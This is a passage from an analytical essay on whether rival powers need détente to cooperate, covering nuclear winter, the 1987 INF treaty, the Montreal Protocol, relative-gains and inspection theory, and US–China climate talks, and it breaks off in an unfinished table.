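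American intelligence analysts did not consider this independent confirmation. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) traced the Soviet work almost entirely to American ideas, data and models. Aleksandrov had brought climate models home from visits to the United States and run a simplified version on a Soviet computer that needed forty hours to simulate one year. The analysts reported that Soviet scientists admitted large uncertainties in private but called the effects certain in public. They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to turn Western opinion against new American weapons.

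Aleksandrov had made his visits under scientific exchange agreements signed in 1972. The joint warning of 1983 therefore came during a confrontation but depended partly on contacts left over from détente.

### Evidence that leaders listened

Sagan appealed to national interest as well as to humanity. He argued that an American first strike would be suicidal even if it destroyed every Soviet missile, because smoke from Soviet cities could still ruin American harvests. In March 1985 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said instead that an effective deterrent was the best assurance against nuclear winter. He also rejected Sagan's proposal for a joint US–Soviet study, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. That month Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger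 sent Congress *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), which discussed the administration's weapons programs and missile defense in light of the hypothesis and found no reason to change course. A few months later, consultants studying nuclear winter warned the Pentagon that existing plans to evacuate cities would not necessarily improve long-term chances of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

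Velikhov said he had personally briefed Gromyko, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov and the former chief of the General Staff. In December 1984 the CIA analysts still expected no change in Soviet weapons policy. They thought the science was not yet convincing enough, and that Soviet leaders saw no sign of Washington changing its programs in response. Each government could therefore use the other's inaction to justify its own.

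*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case that the hypothesis influenced both Reagan and Gorbachev. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might "wipe out the earth as we know it". He recalled a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Soviet models had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". According to *Smithsonian Magazine*, Gorbachev also mentioned Sagan to Reagan as a major influence when they met in 1988. Robock did some of the early modeling, so the paper partly assesses his own influence.

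The evidence about Reagan is weaker than it looks. He said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a year and a half before Sagan's article. Robock, Xia and Mian say in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (*Physics Today*, 2026) that the prospect of nuclear winter helped motivate Reagan and Gorbachev to make that declaration together in 1985. It may have strengthened Reagan's belief, but it cannot have been its source. Other things frightened him in the autumn of 1983 too. In October he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". After Able Archer he wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone ought to tell them no one intended one.

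Nuclear winter research could plausibly have influenced Gorbachev through Velikhov, who accompanied him to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. But Gorbachev made his most direct statement about its influence fifteen years after the decisions it explains. Von Hippel and colleagues, who worked with Velikhov on arms control throughout these years, describe work on missile defense, test monitoring and warhead detection in their account of how scientists helped to end the arms race, but never mention nuclear winter. Nuclear winter probably reinforced what Gorbachev already wanted to do, and it gave him a respectable scientific reason for doing it.

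### How the estimates have held up

By the late 1980s several groups with better models had found milder effects, and some scientists spoke of a "nuclear autumn". Research nearly stopped when the Cold War ended. It resumed in 2007 with models that could follow the smoke for a decade, which showed that it would stay aloft for years. In simulations that Robock and colleagues describe in *Physics Today*, 150 million tons of soot, which a war with today's American and Russian arsenals could still produce, brings freezing summers to much of the Northern Hemisphere. They report that a war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tons into the upper atmosphere would cool the world by more than 1°C and cut global production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. In their worst case, about six billion people would starve, assuming that international trade stopped.

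Scientists mostly agree about what soot would do in the upper atmosphere, but not about how much would get there. A team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory predicts far less than the university groups do. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian scientists have been on one side of the disagreement since the 1980s and the weapons laboratories on the other. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did no modeling of its own. It identified the main gaps in knowledge as what there is to burn in a modern city, how the fires would spread and how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is to report on the subject in 2027. Scientists were right to raise the danger in 1983, although they could not have known how likely it was and still do not know.

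### From confrontation to the missile treaty

| Date | Event | New binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | American and Soviet scientists present nuclear winter | None |
| November 1983 | American missiles arrive in Europe; Soviet negotiators leave the missile talks | None |
| January 1984 | Reagan calls for dialogue in a conciliatory speech | None |
| January 1985 | George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Gromyko agree to resume arms talks | None |
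| August 1985 | Gorbachev, five months in office, stops Soviet nuclear tests; Reagan declines to join | None |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva | None |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit fails over missile defense | None |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Abolition of land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers |

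At Geneva the two leaders agreed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that neither side would seek military superiority. The statement, which came two years after the scientists' warning and two years before the treaty, did not require either side to give up any weapons. It is the clearest case of leaders at the highest level framing a threat as one shared by all humanity.

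So the framing came before relations improved, and new limits came only afterward. Confrontation prevented new agreements, but it didn't end the existing limits on strategic arms. The Senate never approved the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June 1979, yet both governments largely observed its ceilings through the worst years of confrontation in the early 1980s. The United States deliberately exceeded one of them in November 1986, a year after the Geneva summit.

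The terms of the 1987 treaty also dated from earlier, when Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles and Moscow refused. Gorbachev later accepted them, even though the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In return, the United States gave up the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes.

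At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons, but they failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Sears's theory predicts such a failure when one side expects a new technology to upset the balance of power. Soviet scientists under Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had meanwhile been advising their government that cheap countermeasures could defeat a space-based defense. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. The scientists' advice probably made that decision easier, and the two countries signed a treaty ten months later.

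Inspection also became easier under Gorbachev. In July 1986 he let American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than a few short visits a year. The new treaty stationed American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. Monitoring technology had improved since 1963, but most of this change came from a political decision that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, would probably not have made. Still, the treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed because, as a Reagan administration official told the Senate, verifying their destruction would have been too intrusive.

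Of all the Cold War agreements, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty best supports the view that rivals need détente before they can give up weapons they value. The treaty did not survive once relations worsened. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, and in August 2019 it withdrew.

### Chlorine and the ozone layer

Crutzen also did early work on ozone, a gas in the stratosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands more. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer, eye disease and crop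 damage.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. International negotiations began in January 1982, a month after the Polish government imposed martial law and Reagan responded with sanctions against Moscow. The talks continued through the war scare. On March 22, 1985, eleven days after Gorbachev took office, the United States, the Soviet Union and about twenty other governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They had settled its terms before he came to power, but members promised only to cooperate on research and exchange data, not to limit CFCs.

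The main dispute at Vienna was between allies. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had largely banned CFC spray cans and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it had adopted at home, which left its factories room to grow.

Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s over Halley Bay, the Antarctic station Britain had built for the International Geophysical Year. The negotiators met again in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to cut CFCs, though nobody had yet proved that CFCs were to blame. The Montreal Protocol froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten more years to comply.

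The 1986 baseline was a problem for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan to 1990 included new CFC factories. The negotiators wrote a clause letting a country add the output of such plants to its baseline. The plants had to be in the national plan before 1987, under construction or contract by the date of the protocol, and finished by the end of 1990. The country's annual consumption also had to stay below half a kilogram per person. The clause did not name the Soviet Union but fitted it exactly. Moscow signed the protocol on December 29, three weeks after the missile treaty.

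Trade measures discouraged other countries from staying out of the protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers within a year of when it took effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. A country that refused to join would lose customers, and would lose more as membership grew. Without these bans, manufacturers might have moved to countries with no limits on CFCs.

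### Better relations or low cost?

Cheap substitutes for the CFCs in most spray cans already existed. The CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company then dropped its opposition to international limits. It could expect to profit from replacements that less advanced competitors would struggle to make.

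In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits of American cuts would have been about sixty-five times their cost, so the United States did not have to trust its rivals to find the cuts worthwhile. These figures depend on uncertain forecasts and on the value officials assigned to a life, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would not change this conclusion.

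The relative-gains problem hardly arose between the superpowers, because a few thousand tons of refrigerant made no difference to the military balance. Verification was light, with governments reporting their own production and stations around the world able to measure the total amount in the air. Some American officials resisted strong controls. Newspapers reported in May 1987 that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, wanted people to protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead of relying on a treaty. Reagan, who had had skin cancer, overruled the opponents.

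Better US–Soviet relations may have made Moscow more willing to publish its production figures and to accept cuts as well as research. But the Vienna talks had continued through the confrontation, and at Montreal the Americans had more trouble with the European Community than with the Soviets. The low cost of complying with the protocol mattered much more. The protocol would probably have taken a similar form even if Gorbachev had never come to power, though Moscow might have joined later. That year's missile treaty demanded more of both sides, which had to destroy new weapons and let in each other's inspectors.

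In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol tightened it, agreeing to abolish CFCs altogether. After the Soviet economy collapsed, Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline. Other governments helped pay to close its CFC factories, and it stopped production at the end of 2000.

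## What the historical cases show together

Most of the cases so far are well known because governments signed an agreement. Testing whether relaxed relations make cooperation more likely also requires looking at failed attempts, including any that failed when relations were good. Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal is the clearest example.

### Open Skies, 1955

On July 21, 1955, during the thaw that followed the treaty on Austria, Eisenhower startled the Geneva summit by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, as Leffler recounts in *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry* (2023). Each side could then see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Moscow definitively rejected the idea on August 4, according to McDonnell.

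Khrushchev regarded the proposal as a scheme for spying, with some reason. A Soviet officer could already buy maps of the United States, read its newspapers and drive past many of its bases. Washington knew so little about Soviet forces that it was building the U-2 to find out more. Even though the summit was friendly and the terms were the same for both sides, the Americans stood to learn much more from the offer.

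The idea worked much later, when members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which limited what each flight could reveal. The observed country could check beforehand that the aircraft carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The United States withdrew in 2020. Russia left in December 2021, partly because the remaining members could not guarantee that they would keep their data from Washington, The Fulcrum reports.

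### Twelve attempts and four questions

| Case | Relations from proposal to execution | Leaders' framing | What the superpowers gave up | Did it hold when relations worsened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Alliance breaking down | Humanity in public, national security in private | Would have ended the American monopoly and the Soviet bomb program | No agreement |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Thaw | Fear of surprise attack | Would have cost Moscow much more secrecy than Washington | No agreement |
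| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Tension, then two Berlin crises | Fallout in public, weapons advantage in private | Little at first, more each year | Survived the first Berlin crisis but not the second |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Tension, thaw at signature, rupture at ratification | "All mankind" in public, denying the continent to the rival in private | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Test ban, 1963 | Crisis, thaw at signature, then rivalry | Peace and fallout in public, China in private | Tests above ground, after long series of them | Yes, apart from leaks |
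| Smallpox, 1965–1980 | Proposed in tension; commitments during the Vietnam War; mostly détente afterward | Humanity and cost abroad, anti-communism at home | Vaccine, staff and money | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Hostility over Vietnam, lull at signature | Humanity in public, other countries' bombs in private | The NATO fleet; objections to American bombs in West Germany | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Soviet refusal in 1967, détente at signature | Humanity in public, cost and advantage in private | Defenses that neither could yet build | Mostly, until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
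| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Proposed in 1968, détente at signature | Humanity in public; in private, Washington thought the weapons useless and Moscow feared falling behind | A whole category of weapon | Moscow broke it from the start |
| Missile talks, 1981–1983 | Confrontation | National security, despite warnings of nuclear winter | Would have removed the missiles banned in 1987 | No agreement |
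| Missile treaty, 1987 | Proposed in confrontation, lasting relaxation at signature | The shared danger of nuclear war | Nearly 2,700 missiles | No; it collapsed in the 2010s |
| Ozone, 1982–1987 | Talks began in confrontation, relaxation at the protocol | Health and cost | Chemicals with affordable substitutes | Yes, though Russia missed a deadline |

Leaders appealed to humanity in most of the successes, but they also did so in the failure of 1946, so public language does not distinguish success from failure. Private motives are harder to reconcile with Sears's expectation that states cooperate when the humanity framing defeats the national-security framing. In most of the successes, officials had concluded that the agreement was good for their own side.

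### One exception or a rate of success

The claim that cooperation strictly requires détente is false, because one clear exception is enough to refute it and there are two. The superpowers committed themselves to smallpox eradication and the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, before détente and outside any thaw.

Many people who say that détente must come first probably mean something weaker, that cooperation is more likely under détente. Testing that claim requires comparing how often attempts at cooperation succeed in relaxed periods and in tense ones, because a single exception can't refute it and a list of successes can't support it.

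Suppose an attempt counts as a success if the governments made a commitment and either largely kept it for ten years or completed the task. Relations count as relaxed only during the two long periods of détente, from late 1969 to 1979 and from 1985 to 1991. A success is dated by its signature or commitment, and a failure by the refusal or collapse.

| Only long relaxations count | Success | Failure |
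|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 3 (ABM Treaty, 1987 missile treaty, ozone) | 1 (biological weapons) |
| Tense | 4 (Antarctica, test ban, smallpox, non-proliferation) | 4 (atomic energy, Open Skies, moratorium, missile talks) |

Three of four attempts at cooperation succeeded in relaxed periods, and four of eight succeeded in tense ones. The tense cases include the Antarctic Treaty and the test ban, though governments signed both during thaws. Counting them as relaxed-period cases raises the success rate in relaxed periods to five in six (83 percent) and lowers it in tense periods to two in six (33 percent), which makes détente look close to essential.

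That recoding is unfair, though, because it applies a new rule only to the successes. Open Skies, which failed, also came during a thaw.

| Thaws count as relaxed | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 5 | 2 |
| Tense | 2 | 3 |

The success rates are now 71 percent in relaxed periods and 40 percent in tense ones. This is the fairest of the three counts if a thaw is enough, but a thaw is not détente, so the result supports a weaker claim than the original. Reclassifying a single case also changes the rates substantially. If the moratorium counts as a success because it lasted nearly three years, the rate for tense periods rises to 60 percent. If the biological convention counts as a success, as Sears classified it, the rate for relaxed periods rises to 86 percent.

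Twelve cases are too few to settle the question. If relations made no difference, at least five of the seven successes would fall in the relaxed row by chance about 31 percent of the time. Even with the unfair recoding, the figure is 12 percent. A larger sample is possible, since Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but someone would have to judge the state of relations for each one and find failed attempts for comparison.

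The absence of an acute crisis fits the cases better than détente does as a possible precondition for cooperation. None of the seven successes came when either leadership feared war within days or weeks. Such moments were rare, so this may also be chance, but leaders who feared imminent war would understandably have little time for a treaty.

### Famous successes and reversed causes

Leffler lists twelve major agreements from 1955 to 1987 as evidence that American presidents cooperated with Moscow throughout the Cold War. Six came during the long relaxations, when four or five would be expected by chance, and three more came during thaws. The other three are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a cultural exchange agreement signed in January 1958, three months after Sputnik. The list shows that agreements outside détente were fairly common, but it leaves out failed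 attempts, so it cannot show how much harder those agreements were to reach.

Failed attempts at cooperation are hard to count. Officials who expect a refusal often propose nothing. This probably happens most when relations are bad, so leaving out the proposals they never made makes tense periods look better for cooperation than they were. Both superpowers also made sweeping disarmament proposals mainly for show, and counting those would add failures that are weak evidence of whether a serious offer could have succeeded. McDonnell avoided part of this problem by choosing one failure, one partial success and one success, but three cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

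Cooperation may also lead to détente. Khrushchev told Kennedy that the test ban could lead to "the end of the cold war". If agreements improve relations, the years in which they are reached will tend to become years of lower tension. If Khrushchev had accepted Open Skies, historians might now describe 1955 as the start of a détente.

A third factor can also produce both détente and an agreement. Leffler quotes Nixon complaining that Congress would not fund a continued arms race, in either offensive or defensive weapons. Nixon wanted both détente and the missile treaties partly because he could not afford the alternative. The shortage of money might have led to the treaties even if relations between the two governments had stayed cold.

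### The theory of relative gains

Joseph Grieco gave the best-known explanation of why rivals refuse agreements that would benefit both of them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each watches how its power compares with others'. As Lieshout quotes him, a state will refuse or abandon an arrangement if its partners gain relatively more, even if this means giving up "large absolute gains".

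Grieco wrote this as U = V − k(W − V). U is how much a state values an agreement, V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the difference. If one state gains 4 and its partner gains 6, the first state values the agreement at 4 − 2, or 2, when k is 1, and accepts. When k is 3, it values the agreement at 4 − 6, or −2, and refuses.

Grieco expected states to worry more about a partner gaining more than they do when that partner is an adversary, so détente should help by reducing that worry. But negotiators can also make the two sides' gains more nearly equal, and if the gains are exactly equal, a state's sensitivity to gaps makes no difference. This fits the historical cases, since the superpowers cooperated on smallpox, where neither feared the other's gain, and failed to cooperate on atomic energy, where both did.

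Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that they matter much less when more states are involved. A state that loses ground to one partner may gain on another, and if it stays out it may fall behind all of them. He also found that relative gains matter less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. Smallpox vaccination was not a prisoner's dilemma, since Soviet doctors had nothing to gain by cheating. Snidal's argument about the number of states is less helpful for missiles, since in the 1980s only two countries had arsenals large enough to matter much to each other.

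Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face. In his model, a rival's lead is dangerous if the rival can use it to win a war with acceptable losses. When war would ruin the winner too, states can tolerate uneven gains. This would explain why Stalin could not tolerate a temporary American atomic monopoly in 1946, when a dozen bombs were too few to make war unthinkable. It would also explain why Khrushchev could sign a test ban in 1963 despite being far behind in missiles.

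Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated how much concern about relative gains limits cooperation in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. None of them held that the concern is always decisive, and Grieco's formula allows enemies to agree if the terms are even enough.

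### Why inspections are dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states arming against each other so seldom allow inspections. Two such states could usually agree to keep the same balance with fewer weapons and save the money. The standard explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state may arm secretly while the other watches. With the symbols slightly simplified, an agreement without inspectors is possible if

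δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. λ is the chance that a secret effort produces a new weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side's own intelligence detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than it would be if caught and punished, c is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight each side gives to the next period. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

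If S is 10, G is 40, λ is 0.2, c is 1 and δ is 0.99, cheating is worthwhile unless τ is at least about 0.62. A government can then safely sign if its satellites would catch seven in ten such attempts, but not if they would catch only half.

Inspectors can make cheating easier to detect, but they may also learn where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. No agreement is possible if inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other. Otherwise, states can agree without trusting each other, whatever their intentions.

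The interwar years show that states may resist arms inspection even when they are not hostile to each other. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 because spies and newspapers could count ships that took years to build. They never limited armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because its military stores were dangerously low, and it particularly did not want this known to France, which it had promised to defend.

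But hostility can make the trade-off worse. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself, since Washington was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The same inspections would have been less dangerous to him if Washington had wanted him to stay in power.

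The two rounds of missile talks in the 1980s are harder to interpret. In the first, Washington proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them itself. In the second, American experts devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to the Soviet leaders' lower estimate of the risk of inspections. But those leaders were trying to improve relations with Washington, so détente may have caused the lower estimate.

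They argue that a proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, while similar talks led to the 1972 agreement on strategic arms (SALT I), because satellites had by then become good enough to count missile silos. Détente had also begun in between, so this comparison also can't show whether better monitoring or better relations made the agreement possible. As with the test ban, though, easier monitoring may explain some of the cooperation that people attribute to better relations.

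### Agreements as a way of competing

John Maurer doubts that an arms control agreement is evidence of cooperative intentions. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he distinguishes between pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that American officials wanted the ABM Treaty for different reasons.

In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, proposed Safeguard, an antimissile system with a dozen sites to defend American cities and missiles. He and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a much better defense than anything the Soviets could build. In August the Senate approved the first phase only when the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then began to favor a strict treaty, because it would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress was willing to fund for the United States. When Congress seemed likely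 to pay for more, they demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon later settled for equal numbers.

State Department diplomats wanted to stop missile defenses permanently. Laird and Packard wanted to delay Soviet defenses while American research continued, so they insisted on the right to test and to withdraw. Both groups could support the same text because they were thinking about different periods. Kissinger wanted a freeze that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

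In *Competitive arms control*, Maurer (2022) extends the argument, contending that American leaders used the talks to steer the nuclear competition toward areas where the United States was strong. The evidence about Soviet motives is much thinner. Still, if even the leading agreement of the détente years was partly a competitive move, governments can sign such agreements without first giving up the competition. Maurer's account also modifies Grieco's by making agreement depend on how each side estimates the gains. Both can sign if each believes it will come out ahead.

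McDonnell, in his study for the research organization CNA, identifies three conditions that make nuclear cooperation between great powers more likely to develop and last, and good relations are not among them. The conditions are that officials do not think relative gains are at stake, that they are willing to give up short-term benefits for long-term ones, and that cheating is hard to conceal.

These conditions fit the twelve cases better than détente does. Open Skies promised the Americans a large relative gain, and cheating on the biological convention was easy to hide. But McDonnell drew his conditions from cases whose outcomes he knew, all from before 1967. Hostility also affects at least one of the conditions, because leaders worried about war over Berlin were bound to think less about the next decade.

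Long horizons also have a drawback. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, first identified by Thomas Schelling, between the shared benefits of agreeing and each side's wish to get the best terms. The longer a treaty is likely to last, the more reason each side has to bargain hard over its terms.

### Linkage and compartmentalization

In February 1969 Nixon told the Soviet ambassador that wars result from political differences, and that the two countries needed to defuse conflicts such as those in Vietnam and the Middle East as well as limit weapons. This was the case for linkage, which tied arms control to progress on political disputes. If such disputes cause wars, an arms treaty alone leaves the cause in place, and a rival that badly wants the treaty may help settle them.

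In practice, linkage produced little. Nixon and Kissinger hoped to use trade as leverage, but their chance to do so faded after Senator Henry Jackson tied trade to the emigration of Soviet Jews. In May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbors, where Soviet ships were unloading. Brezhnev received him anyway. The summit, where they signed the missile agreements, went ahead partly because Moscow did not link arms control to Vietnam.

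The test ban and the 1987 treaty also became possible once Moscow stopped tying them to other demands. McDonnell accordingly advises negotiators to "de-link" possible cooperation from other disputes. They can do this and still trade concessions within a negotiation. In 1922, for example, Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States, and in return the Americans agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific.

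Whether to negotiate with a government that has cheated is a harder question. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that Washington concluded the 1987 treaty while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were still unresolved, and that Moscow addressed them only in 1989. They see this as evidence that cheating need not prevent further agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, argues that Washington habitually overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The biological convention supports the skeptics, but the 1987 treaty supports Egel and Vaynman, since it had its own inspectors and did not rely on Moscow's record.

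### Does rivalry permit only cheap cooperation?

A defender of détente can accept all these exceptions and still have a good argument. When relations were bad, the superpowers agreed to give away vaccine and to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but neither step required them to give up weapons they valued. The National Institute for Public Policy ridicules the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The main agreements under which both superpowers destroyed large numbers of modern nuclear weapons, the 1987 treaty and the strategic arms treaty of July 1991, came during a lasting relaxation of tensions.

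Egel and Vaynman cite the 1987 treaty as an agreement negotiated amid tense relations. Relations were tense when the talks began but not when they ended, so the example does not answer the objection.

Détente, too, usually produced agreements that required little of either side. The ABM Treaty banned defenses that neither side could yet build. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* concludes that it spurred the arms race and led to a sizable buildup. The superpowers did agree to give up a whole category of weapon during détente, biological weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated. Modest agreements seem to be normal between rivals whether relations are good or bad, as McDonnell also finds.

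Some limits on important weapons also held when relations were bad. In the early 1980s the US and Soviet navies retired missile submarines as they launched new ones, to stay within ceilings negotiated during détente. The retired submarines were old, so the sacrifice was modest, but the ceilings still limited forces that each side considered vital.

An agreement can require little of the signatories and still do a great deal of good, as smallpox eradication did. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States shared with Moscow the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and each country was safer if the other had them.

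Détente may still be necessary for deep cuts in weapons that rivals value. The evidence is two treaties, concluded within four years of each other with the same Soviet leader. Vaynman offers another explanation for the first. She argues that a government will not sign an agreement if it is certain that its rival will cheat, but political upheaval in the rival's country makes it less certain, and an agreement with strict monitoring then becomes worth the risk. Gorbachev's arrival created this uncertainty in Washington, and Reagan's political troubles after Iran–Contra may have done the same in Moscow. On September 10, 1987, three months before Reagan signed the treaty, his advisers met with him to settle the remaining issues and were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

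## The United States and China on climate and pandemics

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Beijing what each of their countries would do about climate change. Their *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) called it "one of the greatest threats facing humanity", and their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) repeated the phrase the following September. Yet in the spring of 2020, while Covid-19 was killing people in both countries, the two governments argued for more than three months over a Security Council resolution calling for ceasefires in conflicts elsewhere.

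### Two national targets

Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET*. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and that about 20 percent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Each government set its own target, and nobody could punish it for missing. China reached 20 percent about five years early, while the United States missed its target.

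Both leaders had domestic reasons to make the deal. Chinese cities had severe smog, so the Chinese government already wanted to burn less coal. In 1997 the US Senate had resolved, by 95 votes to none, that the country should not join a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits. A Chinese target weakened that objection, which was about relative gains.

Relations were uneasy but not in crisis. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity but not the climate talks. In September 2016 Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris Agreement together, less than two months after China had rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. This is decent evidence that the two countries could cooperate without détente, but it is weakened by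 the fact that the rivalry was less intense than it later became. Many American officials in 2014 still hoped for a partnership with China.

American domestic politics damaged the Paris Agreement more than any dispute with China did. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, two months after a friendly meeting with Xi in Florida. He complained that it let China keep building coal plants.

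### The oasis and the desert

Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in early 2021 and made John Kerry, a former secretary of state, his climate envoy. Kerry called climate a "critical standalone issue" that the United States and China could deal with separately, the Washington Examiner reported in *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that cooperation, unlike a greenhouse flower, could not bloom in winter. According to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, Washington wanted to keep climate apart from its disputes with China over trade, human rights and the origins of Covid-19, while Beijing wanted to link them.

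In September 2021 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told Kerry that the Americans hoped climate would be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert. According to the official account carried by China Daily (2021), Wang also said that climate cooperation "benefits all mankind".

In September 2021, China warned that climate cooperation could not be separated from its wider relations with the United States. Two months later the two governments nevertheless issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), in which they planned a regular working group and a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022. China also said it would draw up a national methane plan. Relations had improved slightly in the meantime. Canada had released Meng Wanzhou, a Chinese executive it had arrested at Washington's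 request, and Biden and Xi were about to hold a video summit.

### The suspension of August 2022

After U.S. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2, 2022, China held large military exercises around the island. On August 5, it stopped eight kinds of contact with the United States, including three military channels, cooperation against drugs and other crime, and climate talks (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). These contacts resumed at very different times.

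| What China stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|
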